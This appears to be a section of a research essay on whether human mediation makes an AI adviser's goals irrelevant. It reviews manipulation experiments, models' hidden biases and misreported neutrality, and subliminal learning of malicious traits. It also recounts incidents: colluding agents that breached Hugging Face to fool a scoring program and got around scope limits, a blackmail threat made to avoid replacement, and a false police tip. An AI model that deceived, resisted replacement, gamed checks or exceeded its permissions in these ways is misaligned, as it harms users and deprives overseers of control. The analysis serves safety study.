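Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together. If a harmful plan needed 30 of them, and a random predictor gave each one with an independent probability of one half, the chance of getting all 30 would be about one in a billion. They argue that *C* is small because training contains no signal that favours harm. These arguments don't measure either quantity, and independence is a strong assumption because a single goal hidden in the network could produce all 30 errors.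 Bengio and colleagues reply that predictors with such a goal would still be rare, whatever caused their errors, and that the errors would make them fit the data worse. They acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the problem of finding out what a model knows but doesn't put into words.

The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, people who misuse accurate answers, or agents built on top of the predictor, and it doesn't show that the data contain enough information to recognise every hazard. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the system, goes too far in claiming that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because a system that withholds risky answers will sometimes withhold useful ones.

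The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the approach would run into the same alignment failures as agents do, and that it falls short in both theory and practice. Another objection is that any predictor powerful enough to model the world will also form hypotheses about itself, and that persistent errors in its picture of the world could work like goals. Under the definition used here, those errors would count as goals only if some process had selected them for their results. Consequence-invariance is meant to prevent that selection, so the objection depends on whether developers can achieve it in practice.

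The 2026 paper specifies what the labelling software must do but gives no finished algorithm for it. Scientist AI's design also calls for training a predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model, which could be slow and expensive. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that blocks other AI systems' harmful actions. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, notes the criticism that leading models are advancing so quickly that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

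Competition between forecasters could also undo some of the design's benefits. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to choose between versions of the predictor by how accurate their forecasts are after release, but this rule doesn't apply to customers. If newspapers compare several predictors and keep the one with the best record on banks, they will again favour whichever one causes the most predictable outcomes.

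## What experiments show about AI advisers that steer people

A rating or scoring rule can give an AI system a reason to mislead people, but only experiments can show whether real people would be misled. There is strong evidence that AI can steer people when told to. There is much less evidence on whether it does so unprompted because of its own goals, and the evidence on whether people notice and resist is mostly discouraging. All three questions matter for the irrelevance claim.

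### Steering people on instruction

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people an AI adviser that might be working against them. Each participant considered three imaginary decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. About half chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss drug, and the others chose how to handle personal problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget, and one with a subscription that would put the buyer over budget later. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

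The neutral version of the adviser had instructions to help the user. A manipulative version had hidden instructions to promote one of the harmful options. It would earn 100 points, according to its prompt, if the user chose that option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the good one. A second manipulative version had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and false urgency. The table gives the results as percentages of decisions. The figures for the end of the conversation also count people who preferred a harmful option from the start and stayed with one.

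| Adviser | Purchases: switched to a harmful option | Purchases: preferred a harmful option at the end | Personal problems: switched to a harmful option | Personal problems: preferred a harmful option at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3 | 52 | 12.8 | 34 |
| Manipulative | 61.4 | 85 | 42.3 | 63 |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6 | 84 | 41.5 | 60 |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8 percent for the neutral adviser on purchases, but its detailed results give 28.3.)

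People made many bad choices even with the neutral adviser's honest help, so the manipulative adviser's results need to be compared with that baseline. The hidden instructions added about 30 percentage points to the rate of harmful switches. They also deprived people of good advice, since the neutral adviser moved people towards the best purchase in 31.7 percent of decisions and the manipulative one did so in 5.3 percent.

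The list of tactics made almost no difference to people's choices. This suggests that an AI with a harmful goal wouldn't need special training in manipulation. However, nobody in the experiment stood to lose money, and the products were imaginary, so participants couldn't look up independent reviews. A doctor can look up a real drug, so she should do better if she takes the time.

AI can also be more persuasive than expert human persuaders. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments in which nearly 7,000 people discussed policy questions by text with an AI or a human, and had their views measured before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters moved people's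 views by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. After practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, 43 of the debaters tried again, and they still did worse than the AI by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, with about 50 words a message instead of nearly 300. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the humans and AIs, the number of claims strongly predicted how far people's views moved, but the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

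This gives some support to Armstrong's idea of limiting how much an oracle can write. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, and such a limit would make the AI much less useful to a hospital that wanted detailed treatment plans.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could change what people do. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a conversation with a canvasser or an AI, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more, about three times the canvassers' increase.

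These effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision. This is reassuring about politics, where people often have months to reconsider before they vote, but less so about medicine, where a doctor may sign a prescription a minute after reading the advice.

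AI seems able to persuade people even when it argues for something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy.

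### Hidden influence in everyday use

In all these experiments, people had agreed to a conversation about the thing the AI was trying to change. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people mostly talk about other things. They built a chatbot with web search and voice features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week for another eight weeks.

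One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when it could raise the subject naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

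The hidden persuader rarely had an opportunity to discuss basic income. It raised the subject in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When the persuader did raise basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

But rarity doesn't explain the whole difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that the hidden argument moved the people who received it by 0.068 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The passing remarks were weak arguments, and people who received more of them weren't more persuaded.

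Hidden influence can be strong. Sabour and colleagues' advisers hid their aims and changed many decisions, but their users had asked for help with the exact decision that the adviser wanted to influence. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues also suggests that hidden influence is much stronger when the user brings up the subject. Before the main test, they paid some users to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income, and some of this change remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics differ.

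A chatbot with a political goal has few such openings, and people are more likely to notice if it creates more. That is good evidence for the weaker claim that human mediation limits what an AI's goals can do. But doctors consult the hospital's model about treatments all day, so if its goal concerns which drug they prescribe, nearly every conversation gives it an opening.

### Models' own preferences in their advice

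In these experiments, researchers gave the AI its aim, but the irrelevance claim also covers goals that a model acquires in training. Advice can also change people's behaviour when nobody is trying to steer them. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) let some of about 4,000 Americans talk to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their household finances. The assistant generally recommended spending less, and its advice changed both planned and actual spending. Spending less may have been good advice, so this isn't evidence that the assistant had a goal.

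Researchers can look for a goal behind such a lean by changing a detail that shouldn't affect the answer and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate odd quantities, such as the total number of black spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend. In one version, an estimate above a threshold would send a donation to a good cause and a lower one to a bad cause. The other version swapped the causes.

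The threshold was the model's own median estimate when nobody had mentioned a bet. A model that ignored the bet would therefore land on the good side about half the time. If it landed there with frequency *p*, its bias was

2(*p* − 0.5),

which is 0 for a model that ignores the bet and 1 for a model that always picks the good cause. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, which means that about 90 percent of their estimates landed on the good side. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16, or 58 percent.

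The users had asked for the most accurate estimate. Claude models often revised their calculations until the total fell on the side that led to the good donation, while writing that they were ignoring the bet. Qwen models often wrote openly that they were aiming for the good donation.

This fits the definition of a goal used here, because the models chose their estimates partly for their effects. Only the user could make the donation, so the models were pursuing a result through the user's action. Most people would approve of that result, but someone who wanted to know about giraffes got a less accurate estimate.

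Some of the bias may come from a tendency to please the user, which training on approval can instil. When the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would choose the charity, Claude models still tended to let the user choose, though less strongly. The bias also appeared when the stakes weren't moral, and it was at or near its strongest when the estimate decided only whether the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked.

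Betley and colleagues also found signs of loyalty to the developer. In one test, users asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years and mentioned that they were thinking of investing in an AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slight bias against Google. When users asked for research about whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one, Claude models presented the research as more favourable to leaving if the new job was at Anthropic than if the old job was.

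Many of these biases were small. The researchers invented the tasks for the study and developed most of them by testing Claude models first, so the results don't show which developer's models are worst. They also don't show that the models pursue these aims elsewhere.

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 questions that have no correct answer, on subjects from student debt to wedding etiquette. They first made each model pick a side on each question. Then, in new conversations, a user who leaned towards one side or the other asked the model for help. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the model had picked.

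Suppose a model's replies score +3 when the user agrees with the model and −1 when the user disagrees. The average, 1, measures the influence of the model's own position, and half the difference, 2, measures how far the model follows the user. A model that only flatters would score +4 and −4, which average to 0, so its own position would have no influence.

When the user discussed a question in general terms and disagreed with the model, 46 percent of the replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16 percent when the user agreed. In 85 percent of the critical replies, the model didn't mention having a view of its own.

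Pradhan and colleagues could also change the replies by altering the models' internal activity. In the three models with public weights, they identified a pattern of activity that distinguishes agreeing with the user from disagreeing, and shifted it against the model's own position. The average reply changed sides in two of the models, going from +1.29 to −1.76 in one Qwen model. This is good evidence that the models' positions influenced their advice rather than just happening to match it.

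Still, a model can argue for a position without aiming to convert people to it, and a good adviser sometimes disagrees with the user. On public policy, three models mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 pushed its own view, and two reached no verdict in about 88 percent of their replies.

Developers' tests can miss this kind of influence. According to Pradhan and colleagues, the standard test of political even-handedness asks a model to argue for each side. All six models could do this with almost no trace of their own position, which appeared only when the user wanted help thinking a question through. Betley and colleagues likewise found that Claude models described as generally honest in their published safety reports had biases they did not disclose.

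There is little evidence that a model's own goals steer people. Betley et al. and Pradhan et al. measured what models wrote, and no human user acted on it. Pradhan et al. also cite earlier work in which ordinary conversations with a model had an effect too small to detect. Sabour et al. and Velez et al. measured effects on people, but they had assigned the models' aims themselves.

We can connect the two kinds of study if we assume that people react to slanted advice the same way whether the slant comes from training or a prompt. This is reasonable, since people see only the words. But a slight lean towards the developer's company is probably much weaker than an instruction that offers 100 points for a harmful choice. The experiments make it plausible that an AI's own goals affect what people do, but they don't establish how large the effect is.

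### Whether people notice and resist

Few participants in Sabour and colleagues' study seem to have realised what their adviser was doing. In written comments on the purchases, 13 percent of those with the manipulative adviser mentioned signs of hidden influence, as did 29 percent of those whose adviser also used the tactics. In comments on the personal problems, the figures were 8 and 10 percent. Large majorities called the manipulative advisers helpful. The researchers didn't ask directly about hidden motives, so more people may have been suspicious without saying so.

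Velez and colleagues asked users to rate how biased their chatbot was. Users of the chatbot with hidden instructions rated it slightly more biased than other users rated theirs, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that secretly steered its users might therefore lose some of them, which is a real deterrent.

People can notice an attempt at persuasion without resisting it, however. They easily recognised that the openly persuasive chatbot was trying to change their minds, but it changed them far more than the hidden one did. That isn't necessarily a failure, because someone who changes their mind after hearing good reasons is using AI well. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, from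 manipulation, which deceives them.

People may be unable to tell whether the reasons an AI adviser gives are true. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied (the correlation was 0.05). People also felt they had learned a lot from false claims, just as they did from accurate ones. This is direct evidence against the irrelevance claim's third premise, that people reject output that would serve the system's goals against their own. But it applies mainly to laypeople who didn't look anything up, and a specialist would probably catch more false claims in her own field.

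Simple labels don't seem to help much. In *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, Hedrih (2026) reports on an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, labeled as written by either an AI or a human expert. Most believed the labels, but the labels didn't change how persuasive the messages were. Pradhan and colleagues cite similar research in which warnings changed what people thought of a flattering AI but didn't reliably reduce its influence.

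Labeling advice only as AI-written gives readers no reason to adjust in any particular direction. In the dosing example, the doctor could correct for her adviser because she knew it preferred doses 5 milligrams too high. A more useful warning would give the direction and size of the bias. Velez and colleagues cite two somewhat encouraging studies. In one, models were less persuasive when people perceived them as politically biased. In the other, a brief lesson about AI helped protect people against political persuasion.

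A second adviser might help too, though the evidence is indirect. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the effect of an AI that had argued for a conspiracy theory. But the researchers knew which conversations had misled people. A doctor who asks two models for advice has to work out which is wrong, or whether both are.

An investor would have a reason to look further if two models with different loyalties, such as a Claude model and a GPT model, gave different odds that the AI bubble would burst. But most models leaned towards the good cause on the giraffe question, so agreement between them would have been falsely reassuring.

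Some of the most effective safeguards acted on the AI instead of the person. When Costello and colleagues told models to provide only accurate information, the models became far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them even without that instruction. The AI's willingness to mislead people would have mattered less if they could reliably filter its output.

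Asking for accuracy isn't always enough, as the giraffe estimates show. Betley and colleagues also had coding agents grade answers labeled with the names of different models. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's.

Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could look for hidden persuasion by repeatedly sending chatbots the same prompts and watching for politicised changes in the replies. This should work well for detecting a sudden change in a chatbot's instructions, but less well for detecting a bias that was there from the start, because auditors would have no unbiased earlier version for comparison. In that case, they could vary a detail of the prompt, as Betley and colleagues did, but they would have to guess which detail matters. For example, a test that swaps the names of AI companies won't reveal a preference for a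 particular drug.

### A small effect on a very large number of people

Even a weak influence can matter if a system has enough users. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If a hidden instruction moved 1 percent of them on some question, as in Velez and colleagues' experiment, it would move 12 million people. Human advisers' biases differ and partly cancel out, whereas a single model could push all its users in the same direction.

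The figure of 12 million is hard to defend because the 95 percent confidence interval for the 1-point effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. With 1.2 billion users, that would be anything from 19 million people moving the opposite way to 44 million moving the intended way. A finer measure of opinion, which combined three questions, gave better evidence that the hidden arguments had some effect, but the effect was still small.

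The experiment also pushed each person away from their own view, so nearly everyone had room to shift. A company that wanted to increase support for basic income would gain nothing from users who already supported it. If half of users already did, the estimate would fall to 6 million.

The researchers paid American voters to chat often, and opinions on the issue they studied, basic income, should be relatively easy to change. Ordinary users around the world may never raise the subject. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of one week in September 2026, in which requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude. The weekly surveys also showed no clear sign that the effect grew, so one can't multiply it by the number of weeks.

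The extrapolation could also be too low. The hidden instructions were deliberately restrained, and a company could train a model to be persuasive rather than only prompt it. People may also start asking chatbots for political advice more often. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, so the effect could be considerable if many voters sought out such conversations.

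Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power found in studies hasn't led to real-world influence, even though every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. This is a strong argument against effects as large as the 21 points from a single open conversation, which would be hard to miss if they were common. It is weaker against small effects, because a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a shift of 1 point could easily go unnoticed.

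## What changes when the system is connected to tools

The chatbots in those experiments could only talk. The fourth premise of the irrelevance claim is that such an AI will remain limited to talking, but a hospital could connect its model to the pharmacy in an afternoon. Whether the premise holds depends on how strong the hospital's reasons are for connecting it.

### Why advisers tend to become agents

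Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems that only advise are likely to lose out to systems that act, partly because agents are more valuable. People who ask for advice usually want the task done, and having a human approve every step slows the work down.

A rule from computing called Amdahl's law gives the size of the slowdown. If the human check takes a share *h* of the time per decision, and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

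1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay, so making the program faster can never more than double the system's overall speed. The faster the model gets, the more speed a hospital would gain by dropping the human check. Suppose the hospital's model takes five minutes to write a plan and the doctor takes five minutes to check it. Dropping the check would double the system's speed. If a new model writes the plan in 30 seconds, the total falls from ten minutes to five and a half, and dropping the check would then make the system 11 times faster.

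The delay from human review matters only where speed does. A trading firm can lose a deal by being a millisecond late, but a patient who starts a course of tablets five minutes later is no worse off. The hospital could also hire a second doctor to check twice as many plans, though each check would take just as long. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to AIs that act without human review, but expects the pressure for it to continue.

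Accuracy also creates pressure to remove the human check. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program team up. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked among the program's suggestions, which still helped a great deal. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. If a hospital's doctors reached that stage, having them check the model's plans would make patients worse off on average. The hospital could still defend the check as insurance against a rare but serious failure of the model, but that would be hard to justify to a patient whose doctor had just overruled a correct plan.

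Gwern also argues that acting makes a system better at learning, because it can choose what to find out next. Suppose a drug works only above some threshold, which could be any of 1,024 doses, and each test shows whether one dose works. A system that picks its own tests can halve the range each time and find the threshold in ten tests. A system that learns from ten doses other people picked at random will still have, on average, about 170 possible thresholds left.

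This second argument threatens human mediation less, because a model can choose a test without carrying it out. It can name the next dose to try, and a researcher can decide whether to try it. Some of the choices on Gwern's list, such as which parts of an input a neural network attends to, are made entirely inside the computer. Gwern also argues that an agent can always match an adviser, since it can refrain from acting whenever acting doesn't help. But that assumes the agent has had enough experience to learn when to refrain, which is exactly what a hospital would worry about.

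### When the best advice is to connect the adviser

Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Tools want to become agents* argues that even a system that only gives advice may recommend that it be made an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most capable of them. Armstrong reasons that the best plan for almost any goal is therefore to give the AI that goal and let it act.

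Suppose the hospital asks its model how to prevent the most medication errors for £100,000. The hospital could hire more pharmacists, or it could connect the model to the pharmacy so that the model can correct wrong doses itself at any hour. If the connection would prevent more errors, an honest model will recommend it. The hospital might be right to agree, but humans would then no longer be the only ones acting on the model's output, and that restriction was supposed to make the model's goals irrelevant.

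A plan can also have this effect without mentioning it. Armstrong suggests that the plan could be a complicated scheme that releases the AI as a side effect, or could simply lead people to consult the AI often and do what it recommends.

"Almost any goal" is too strong. One reader pointed out that someone who asks Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get a route to Timbuktu, and most questions people ask an AI are like that. Armstrong's argument applies to open-ended planning by a system that counts itself among the available resources. The same reader proposed telling the tool to do one limited thing and then stop. Armstrong replied that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan can still turn it into an agent.

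Another reader asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent "because each little bit seems like a good idea." That question has held up better than the main argument. People can make these changes without any AI recommending them. For example, Claude Code users wrote standing rules that let some commands run without asking them first, mostly to save themselves a few clicks.

### The predictions of 2012

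Holden Karnofsky contrasted Google Maps, a tool, with an agent. He thought a generally intelligent system could also work as a tool, and that this should be "our default picture" of how such systems would work.

In 2023 he still looked at least half right. GPT-4 could pass the entrance exam for American law schools, but researchers had to coax it through even simple tasks with several steps. It was far more general than sceptics had expected, but people worried about superintelligence had expected much more of an agent.

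The forecast has fared worse since then. By March 2026, more than 2 million people a week were using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic and many Claude Code users no longer rely on a person to approve each command. Developers abandoned advice-only systems because people preferred having the work done for them, as Gwern's first argument predicts, not because such systems had proved impossible.

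However, most people who use AI still use it for advice, so a human normally acts on its output. Even if Codex had tripled its users by September, they would have been only about half a percent of OpenAI's 1.2 billion users. That comparison understates the number of agents, because one person can start hundreds of them. A particular hospital can also decide to keep its model disconnected permanently, so the fourth premise can be true of that hospital even if it is false of the industry.

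### Output that needs no further decision

An adviser's output can also have effects that no person decides on individually, even if the adviser is never connected to tools. Suppose a doctor asks the adviser for a script that orders more medicine every night. She reads it, approves it and starts it. After a year, her one decision has led to 365 orders, many of them based on stock levels and prices she never saw. The second premise, that output has effects only if a person acts on it, is still true, but she acted before anyone could know most of the effects.

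A reader of Armstrong's post described the path from answering questions to being a tool to being an agent as a natural progression in automation. Automated programs can do harm without any AI. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern finds this unsurprising, since a firm that trades at such speed can't have many humans in the process, and the few it has struggle to work out what is wrong before the losses mount.

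Text can also change other AI systems when developers use it as training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a model can pass on its tendencies through data that appear unrelated to them. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. After discarding anything that wasn't a plain list, they trained another copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and about 60 percent afterwards.

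They then did the same with a model that earlier training had made malicious. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the copy trained on the remaining lists still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10 percent of the time. Copies trained on a normal model's numbers did so less than 1 percent of the time.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the first model (the teacher) and the second (the student) start with the same weights, and training has moved the teacher's weights by a small step *d*. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the original output by roughly *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each weight. A student that learns to imitate the teacher on that input moves its own weights by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between the two steps is proportional to

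*d* · *J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²,

which can't be negative. Learning to write the teacher's numbers therefore tends to pull the student towards the teacher in general, including on questions about owls. If the student starts with different weights, the calculation no longer applies, and Cloud and colleagues mostly found no effect between different kinds of model.

A person could have read every list and approved it, because nothing in the numbers would have looked wrong. This is awkward for the claim that an AI's own goals don't matter when only humans act on its output. A person still had to decide to train on the lists, but that decision didn't screen them.

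Later research makes the effect look easier to prevent than this suggests. Zur and colleagues proposed that models link certain numbers with certain animals, so that making "owl" more likely also makes particular numbers more likely. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues then found, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, that the effect doesn't require such links. Most of it came from the few places in the data where teacher models with different preferences would have written different things, and ignoring those places during training mostly removed it. Rewording the prompts usually suppressed it too. A developer has little reason to worry about this route when training on another company's output or on reworded data, but more reason when training each new model on its predecessor's output.

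### The same model with new powers

A hospital that gives its AI adviser access to the pharmacy normally keeps the same model. Developers sell the same weights as a chatbot and as an agent, with different instructions and surrounding software, so the agent keeps whatever training instilled. If the hospital let the model place its own orders, the bad plans that doctors used to stop would reach patients too.

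A tendency that seems harmless may become dangerous once the system is connected to tools. Suppose training has rewarded a model for never giving up. If a doctor asks it a question it can't answer, she gets three pages of confident speculation, which she ignores. If the hospital lets the same model fetch patients' records, and the records system denies it access to one, the same tendency leads it to look for another way in.

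Good behaviour learned in conversation is less reliable once a system has tools. In one test, a Claude model with access to a fictional company's email threatened to blackmail an employee to keep the company from replacing it. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic now believes the behaviour came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. Anthropic's safety training had centred on conversations, which was enough for systems that only converse but not for systems with tools. Anthropic says it has removed the behaviour from newer models.

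Someone who defends the irrelevance claim could reply that if developers can test a system's goals again before connecting it to tools, nobody needs to care about those goals while it only gives advice. The hospital could build a copy of its pharmacy with imaginary patients, let the model place orders there for a month, and connect it to the real pharmacy only if nothing went wrong.

This is sensible, and it works well for anything the model does often, but rare behaviour is harder to find. If a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, a test with 1,000 tasks will miss it about 90 percent of the time, and the hospital would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Testing before the connection also requires a definite moment of connection, and a user who adds one more standing rule won't commission a month of tests first. Testing an agent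 also involves giving it something to act on, which carries its own risk.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone on a virtual computer cut off from the internet. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for much of the industry.

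Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. But they had also read about the test online and wrongly concluded that its scoring program would check how they got their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked so that they could fool it.

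OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check how they got their answers.

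The company traces part of the behaviour to a training run that contributed to the main model. During that run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced this. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without some of its usual safeguards. The rest were running an internal research model.

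No person approved any of the steps. One agent paused, noting that it shouldn't harm real systems without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as though it had permission. Other agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

Human approval would probably have made a large difference here, even if the people had been careless. If an attack needed 20 dangerous commands and a person refused each one 13.6 percent of the time, as Anthropic's paid testers did, all 20 would get through only about 5 percent of the time (0.864²⁰). At the 5 percent refusal rate of testers who had already seen 50 or more requests, all 20 would get through 36 percent of the time. These repeated chances to refuse help against long plans, but not against a single wrong prescription. But people could not have approved each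 command from tens of thousands of agents, and the obvious substitute is to monitor the agents with other AI systems. OpenAI had such monitors but wasn't running them on this test. It later found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI also built a new test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it. The rate of attacks could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. That supports the view that developers can test and restrain agents before giving them tools. It also shows that a test under one set of conditions is a poor guide to how a model will behave under another. The breach happened during a test.

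### A false tip to the police

Three months later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. Claude models had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on which pages they could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world effects.

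*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On July 18, it came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them, and submitted the form. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

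An adviser with the same instructions would have produced a tasteless example of a form, and a person would have had to copy it onto the police site. Almost nobody would have done so, because the mistake was obvious to anyone who looked.

Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that a model which can't finish a task as given works around the restriction instead of stopping. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), the company thinks clearer tasks might have prevented some of the failures, but acknowledges that people give AI vague tasks every day. Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

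The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. Serious cases seem rare, though. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for unauthorised access to outside systems and found four incidents, all of which it already knew about, and no others of similar severity.

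### Aims of their own, or instructions followed badly

People disagree about what these incidents show. SE Gyges argues that the supposedly rogue systems "were told to hack into things" and made a reasonable mistake about which things to hack. OpenAI's (2026) first account of the breach, from July, gives this reading some support, since it described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and as going to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. Archer and Suhendra, who regard language models as plot extenders, also deny that the breach is evidence of rogue AI.

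The Philadelphia case fits this reading well. Nothing suggests that the model had any goal involving murder investigations. It was following someone's instruction to invent tasks and carry them out.

"A reasonable mistake" is a poor description of the Hugging Face breach. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly limited the agents to one specified weakness in each target program. The agents discussed this limit at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain as an overenthusiastic attempt to do what OpenAI had asked.

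Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to four organisations' real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected the models to the real internet. For a more direct test of whether the models attacked only because they believed the instructions, researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. However, Anthropic stresses that the models only ever tried to solve the exercises, and in some cases tried to stop.

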